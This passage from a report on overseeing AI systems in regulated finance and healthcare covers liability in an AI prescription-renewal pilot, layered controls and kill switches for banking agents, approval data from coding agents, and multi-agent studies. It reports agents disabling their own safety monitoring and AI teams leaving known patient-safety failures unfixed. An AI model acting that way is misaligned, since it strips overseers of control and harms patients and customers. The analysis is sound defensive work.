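| Doctronic, the developer | Required a recent blood test | The state did not require one for this medicine |
| Physician who reviewed earlier renewals | Warned that the AI lacked test results | "I never saw this patient" |
| State agency | Made patients share their records | That would have excluded people without a doctor |
| Pharmacist | Questioned the renewal | The pharmacy's records showed no kidney problem |
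| Patient | Reported the test result | "Nobody told me about it" |

The clinician who ordered the blood test is a sixth party and may have the weakest defense. If the clinician saw the result and did not contact the patient, the patient might have a conventional malpractice claim unrelated to the AI.

Doctronic operated the control that failed. It answers to the state office that signed its agreement, and that office can end the pilot. The medical board licenses physicians, and the software has no licence for the board to revoke.

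Compensation is harder to obtain because, according to Jaiswal and colleagues, Doctronic's terms deny that the service creates a physician–patient relationship, cap damages and require each patient to go to arbitration individually. Malpractice claims usually depend on such a relationship because it creates the duty of care. The company carries malpractice insurance, and the state's agreement preserves patients' legal remedies. But insurance generally pays only when the company is liable, so a patient would first have to overcome the terms. Stanford Law School's *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) also raises doubts about accountability because the terms disclaim liability.

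The patient may also struggle to prove what happened. The state's agreement relieves Doctronic of the usual duty to keep a medical record for each patient and give it to her. Without a record of her answers and the AI's reasons, she can't easily show whether the AI ignored a warning or never received one. Individual arbitration makes proof harder because it is usually private, and ten patients with the same injury might never learn about each other.

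While physicians still approve every renewal, each one can be traced to a clinician, so the criticism that nobody is clearly answerable applies mainly to the later phases. Before those begin, the state could require Doctronic to accept liability for wrong renewals as if a physician had issued them, and to give patients their records on request. Doctronic would then have a direct financial reason to find out about blood tests, and patients would not have to work out which of the other parties to sue.

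### An owner for each layer

Loring and Baptista suggest testing a control by asking what triggers it, who performs it, what information and authority that person has, when it happens, what evidence it leaves, how the firm responds to a problem and what changes as a result. The mortgage bank could record the answers in a table like the one below and make one senior manager answerable for all of it.

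| Layer | Owner | Evidence | Duty to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation | Head of model validation | Test cases, results, model version, types of customer covered | Refuse the launch, or retest when the model or the mix of customers changes |
| Automated pre-action check | Head of lending operations | Log of blocked and passed letters, results on known errors | Hold letters when the check fails or lacks data |
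| Human approval | Head of lending operations for workload and training; the employee for each decision | The employee's own payment figure, time spent, share of planted errors caught | Employee rejects or escalates doubtful drafts; head cuts the caseload if the catch rate falls |
| Post-action review | Head of quality, outside the lending department | How the team chose its sample, errors found, their causes | Correct every similar letter and tell the owners of the earlier layers |
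| Monitoring | Chief risk officer | Trends in errors, overrides, complaints and requests; vendor's change notices | Pause the system when a preset limit is reached |
| Internal audit of all the layers | Head of internal audit | Sample letters traced from request to outcome | Report each gap to the board until its owner closes it |

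## How do the layers work when an AI agent takes many actions?

A bank employee can read a whole letter before it goes out, but an AI agent handling a customer's case may take dozens of actions, such as opening records, changing account details, writing to another firm and moving money. Most of these actions are harmless on their own, so an employee who reviews them one at a time has little reason to refuse any of them.

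Small error rates add up over many actions. Suppose an agent takes 24 actions per case and gets each one wrong 0.5% of the time. If the errors are independent, about 11% of cases (1 − 0.995²⁴) contain at least one wrong action. Approving every action at 20 seconds each takes eight minutes per case, or 40 hours for 300 cases. Approving only the result is quicker but comes too late if the agent has already sent a payment.

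A sequence of actions can also be dangerous even when no single action is. An agent might have permission to change a customer's phone number, send a security code to the number on file and pay a refund to a new account. In that order, the three actions could let a fraudster who knows the customer's password take her money.

### A disputed card payment

Suppose someone logs in as a bank's customer, disputes a £480 card payment to an electronics shop and asks for the refund to go to a new account. The customer made the payment herself, and the person asking for the refund is a fraudster. The bank's agent would normally take 24 actions:

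| Stage | Actions | Can the bank undo them? | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the claim, the account and past payments | 15 | Nothing to undo | Narrow permissions |
| Propose a plan | 1 | Nothing to undo | Employee approves the plan |
| Block the card and order a new one | 2 | Yes, with some inconvenience | Supervisor can interrupt |
| Claim the money back from the shop's bank | 1 | Partly | Employee has approved it in the plan |
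| Pay £480 to the new account | 1 | Often not | Separate approval, then a holding period |
| Write to the customer and close the case | 4 | Partly | Later review of the action log |

Narrow permissions limit the damage an agent can do, whatever it decides. The bank could let the agent open only this customer's records and refund up to £500, and only to the account that was charged. The agent would then have to escalate the fraudster's request, even if it saw nothing suspicious. The bank also needs a limit on total refunds, or the fraudster could dispute ten payments of £480. The payment system should enforce these limits, because an agent can misread a limit that exists only in its instructions.

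An employee who approves the plan can see the actions together. Neither a recent password change nor a refund to a new account would look odd alone, but seeing them side by side in a short plan should arouse suspicion. The agent may depart from the plan when the shop's bank replies, so software should compare its actions with the approved plan and require new approval if they differ.

The payment to the new account needs its own approval just before it happens, because the agent may have learned something since the employee read the plan. Certavixx Technologies, a vendor that responded to the FSB's consultation on AI, says the draft's controls for agents include approval checkpoints and dual authorisation of financial transactions. Under dual authorisation, a second person would have to agree before the £480 left the bank.

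A holding period delays the payment after approval. It helps only if something can reveal the error in the meantime, so the bank should alert the customer through her old phone number and e-mail address. Suppose 2% of these payments are wrong and each day's delay costs an honest customer £1:

| Length of hold | Wrong payments discovered in time | Expected loss avoided on £480 | Cost of delay | Net benefit |
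|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 60% | £5.76 | £1 | £4.76 |
| 3 days | 75% | £7.20 | £3 | £4.20 |
| 7 days | 80% | £7.68 | £7 | £0.68 |

A one-day hold is best here. For a £5,000 payment with the same cost of delay, a three-day hold would be worth £72 and a one-day hold only £59. If the law sets a deadline for a refund, the hold has to end before that deadline.

A supervisor can interrupt the agent during the run, but cannot follow 50 cases at once. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation* notes that the FSB recognises in its draft that real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions does not scale. The bank therefore needs alerts for unusual behaviour, such as an agent taking 60 actions on one case or repeatedly retrying a payment the system has refused.

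The supervisor also needs a safe way to stop the agent. If the agent stops after blocking the old card but before ordering a new one, the customer has no card until someone takes over. American Banker's *72% of banks lack AI model 'kill switches,' failure reporting* quotes Sumeet Chabria, a former Bank of America technology executive, who argues that a kill switch nobody has tested in production isn't a control. He wants banks to rehearse a shutdown, including who can use the switch, what triggers it, what replaces the AI, and who tells the regulator and the customer.

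Afterwards, a reviewer should read the log of a whole case, because a sample of single actions would rarely show a dangerous sequence. The log should record the data the agent read, the actions it tried and failed to take, and who approved the actions it did take. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents had weakened its internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Logs and monitors should therefore be kept where the agent can't alter or disable them.

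### FINRA and the OCC on agents

FINRA's 2026 oversight report lists risks of AI agents. An agent may act without human approval or exceed the authority its user intended, and its many steps can make an outcome hard to trace. An agent may also store or disclose sensitive data. A general-purpose agent may lack the knowledge that securities work requires, and a badly designed reward could lead it to decisions that harm investors.

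FINRA suggests that brokers consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to put a human in the loop, how to track the agent's actions and how to restrict them. The dispute agent's controls address all four. But FINRA sets no thresholds, such as a trade size above which a person must approve it, so each broker has to choose its own.

The OCC's framework for examiners begins with the actions an agent has permission to take. According to Morrison Foerster, a bank may document what the agent is and isn't for, who or what can start it, which data and systems it can use, and when a person must review its work or suspend it. The framework also treats broad permissions as a security weakness, because an attacker who takes control of an agent gains whatever access it has.

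Under the framework, a human on the loop must have both the authority and the practical ability to intervene, so a supervisor with 50 cases on screen and no working stop button would not qualify. The framework also covers outside agents that contact the bank, such as a customer's own AI assistant. The dispute bank would have to decide whether such an assistant can open a claim and whether it can also redirect the refund.

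### How users supervise coding agents

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that experienced users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. At the time, Claude Code asked users to approve each action unless they changed the setting.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the user let the agent approve everything automatically | About 20% | Over 40% |
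| Turns (unbroken stretches of work by the agent) that the user interrupted | 5% | About 9% |

Anthropic thinks this means users changed strategy, from approving each action to watching and stepping in when necessary. The Decoder reads the figures less favourably, noting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Neither figure measures how many errors users caught. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. People who keep using the product for hundreds of sessions may have trusted it more from the start.

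The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. This is a form of escalation, and it has the usual weakness that an agent won't ask when it is confident but wrong.

Anthropic also examined almost a million individual tool calls by its customers' agents. Its model Claude classified 0.8% of them as irreversible. At that rate, an agent that took 1,000 actions would need approval for about eight, which is far more practical than approving them all. But nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where people can often undo a change. In the card dispute, one action in 24, or about 4%, is hard to reverse.

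A second set of figures supports having users approve plans instead of single actions. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of requests for single actions but rejected 39% of plans. Many may have rejected a plan because they preferred a different design, not because it was unsafe, but the difference suggests that users read plans more carefully.

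Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During a coding session, each tester saw one approval request for a clearly dangerous command. Anthropic separately ran the same commands past software that judges each action. The published counts imply these results:

| | Software blocked | Software allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
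| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the software caught 89%. Using both would have caught only six more commands than the software alone, because the testers refused only 5% of the dangerous commands that the software allowed, compared with 15% of those it blocked.

The testers' catch rate also fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. This is some of the clearest evidence that repeated approvals dull attention, although testers who clicked through requests quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50. The testers were working on unfamiliar projects with nothing of their own at stake, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its software does better. The experiment used only dangerous commands, so it did not measure false alarms.

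Even so, Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. Its software returns to manual approval if it blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, and the agent can't make progress. The dispute bank could use a similar trigger to pass a case to an employee.

### Matching oversight to the task

*Governed AI-Assisted Engineering* (Kang, 2026) proposes three levels of oversight for agents that write software in regulated firms. Rules assign each task to a level based on its regulatory impact, how close it is to customers, whether the firm can reverse the change, and how sensitive the data are.

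| Level | Example | What people approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lowering the threshold for approving loans | The approach before the agent writes the code, and the release afterwards |
| 2 | Adding a date filter to a mobile banking app | The release |
| 3 | Changing an internal test system | Nothing, unless monitoring finds a problem |

At every level, the agent that wrote the code cannot approve its release. Level 1 works like the card dispute, where an employee approves the plan and then the payment.

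Kang has not tested the proposal in a working firm, but estimates from assumed figures that it would preserve 84–97% of the speed of unsupervised agents. In the central case, 70% of tasks run at 98% of full speed, 20% at 85% and 10% at 55%, which averages 91%. A lender whose software mostly concerns credit decisions would have more level 1 tasks. If its shares were 40%, 30% and 30%, the average would fall to 81%.

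The rules as printed can also give a customer-facing change closely linked to a credit decision less oversight than an internal change with the same link. Software applies the rules in order and stops at the first match, and the rule that assigns customer-facing tasks to level 2 comes before the rule that assigns tasks closely linked to a credit decision to level 1. Applying all the rules and choosing the strictest result would fix this.

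A type of task can move to lighter oversight after at least 20 clean releases in a row if it also meets other conditions, including approval by the compliance function. By the sampling formula used for letters, 20 clean releases are consistent with a failure rate of up to about 14%. A failure rate that high may be acceptable for a test system but not for software that decides who gets a loan.

### Controls that pass separately and fail as a set

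A bank may use many agents, each with its own controls. The contact agent changes a customer's phone number, the security agent sends a code to the new number, and the refund agent pays a refund. All three can pass their checks while the bank pays a fraudster. The bank has to follow the customer's case across all three agents to notice the fraud.

The same problem can arise when agents never communicate. A lending example comes from de la Chica Rodríguez, Vera Díaz and Delgado Romero (2026), in *Compliant with Local Controls, Collectively Discriminatory*, who work at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander. Each component of a lending system subtracts a penalty for uncertainty from its estimate of an applicant's creditworthiness:

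cautious score = estimate − λ × s

Here s is the uncertainty of the estimate and λ is how heavily the component penalises it. Applicants with a short credit history have a higher s because the bank knows less about them. Suppose two applicants have the same estimate, 0.60, and the component approves scores of at least 0.40:

| | Long credit history (s = 0.30) | Short credit history (s = 0.65) |
|---|---|---|
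| λ = 0.3 | 0.51, approved | 0.405, approved |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.45, approved | 0.275, refused |

The component's own control checks that applicants with the same cautious score get the same decision. This check passes in every case because the unfairness arises when the component calculates the score.

De la Chica Rodríguez and colleagues simulated 200 such components and two equally creditworthy groups of applicants. All the components became more cautious in response to the same signal about loan losses. The gap between the groups' approval rates grew from 5 to 41 percentage points, even though none of the components' own controls failed.

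In a second version, a monitor compared approval rates across all the components. When the gap between applicant groups exceeded five points, the monitor reduced the authority of a tenth of the components and corrected their behaviour. This held the gap at 5.2 points. The simulation's design largely guaranteed this result, because the monitor could measure the gap directly and act on it without delay. A real bank may have unreliable data on applicants' groups. The simulation also did not measure what the corrections would cost.

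The paper also proposes a measure of whether the agents' decisions as a whole look as expected:

M₂ = 1 − D / ln 2

D is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. M₂ is 1 if the observed decisions match the expected mix and 0 if they don't overlap at all. Suppose the dispute agents normally refund 60% of claims, reject 30% and escalate 10%, but one week they refund 75%, reject 20% and escalate 5%. M₂ falls only to 0.98, although 15 more claims in every 100 end in a refund. The bank would have to use data from ordinary weeks to decide how small a fall should raise an alarm.

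In another simulation, an alarm based on M₂ gave a median of 65 steps' warning before prohibited actions became too common, compared with 12 for an alarm that counted only prohibited actions. But the researchers had designed the change to begin among permitted actions, which favours M₂. M₂ can also miss serious errors. If the agents refunded the usual 60% of claims but chose the wrong ones, it would stay at 1, so reviewers still have to read individual cases.

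### Responsibility in teams of agents

Agents that work together may also each leave a problem to the others. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where safety conflicted with a business goal. In one task, the agents wrote software to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They had to catch 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. Catching 95% would have cost at least $1,445 per patient, so the agents had to choose which goal to sacrifice.

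Each team had a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model, the share of sepsis cases caught was 59 percentage points lower for software written by teams than for software written by one agent. The gap was about 35 points with two other models and five points or less with the remaining two. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at three points. A bank therefore can't predict how a team will behave from how well the model works alone, or from one test of the team on a different task.

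On the sepsis task, Mythos Preview teams were less likely than a single agent to test the finished software on real data, even though nine agents could have done it. When teams discovered that the software missed patients, they were also less likely to try to fix it. The researchers call this diffusion of responsibility. Across all five models, single agents scored 24 points higher than teams, but only four points higher after the researchers accounted for whether the agents tested the software, discovered the problem and tried to fix it.

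The AI model that classified the agents' behaviour in that analysis had information on how well each team's software had performed. This may have biased its judgements, even though it had to support them with quotations. On the news task, these behaviours consistently explained part of the gap for only one model.

Asking agents to review one another's work did not reliably help, even when their instructions emphasised safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead often helped. The lead was responsible for the whole system and had authority to change any part of it. The most reliable remedy combined a safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager. An independent ethics lead brought similar benefits on ten further tasks, which involved writing consulting proposals, with Claude Opus 4.1, the model that had shown a clear gap between teams and single agents.

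These settings are far from regulated work. The agents built small programs or wrote proposals, no patient depended on the results, and no employee or regulator checked them. All the models came from Anthropic. A hospital or bank would rarely give a team two goals that could not both be met, though many give staff conflicting goals.

The dispute bank could still test the idea cheaply on old cases, including some with planted fraud. If separate agents check the customer's identity, assess the claim and pay the refund, the bank could make one of them responsible for the whole case and let it halt any step. It should compare the results with those of a single agent doing all three tasks. The lead agent may miss the same problems as the other agents if it runs on the same model, so an employee should still approve payments to new accounts.
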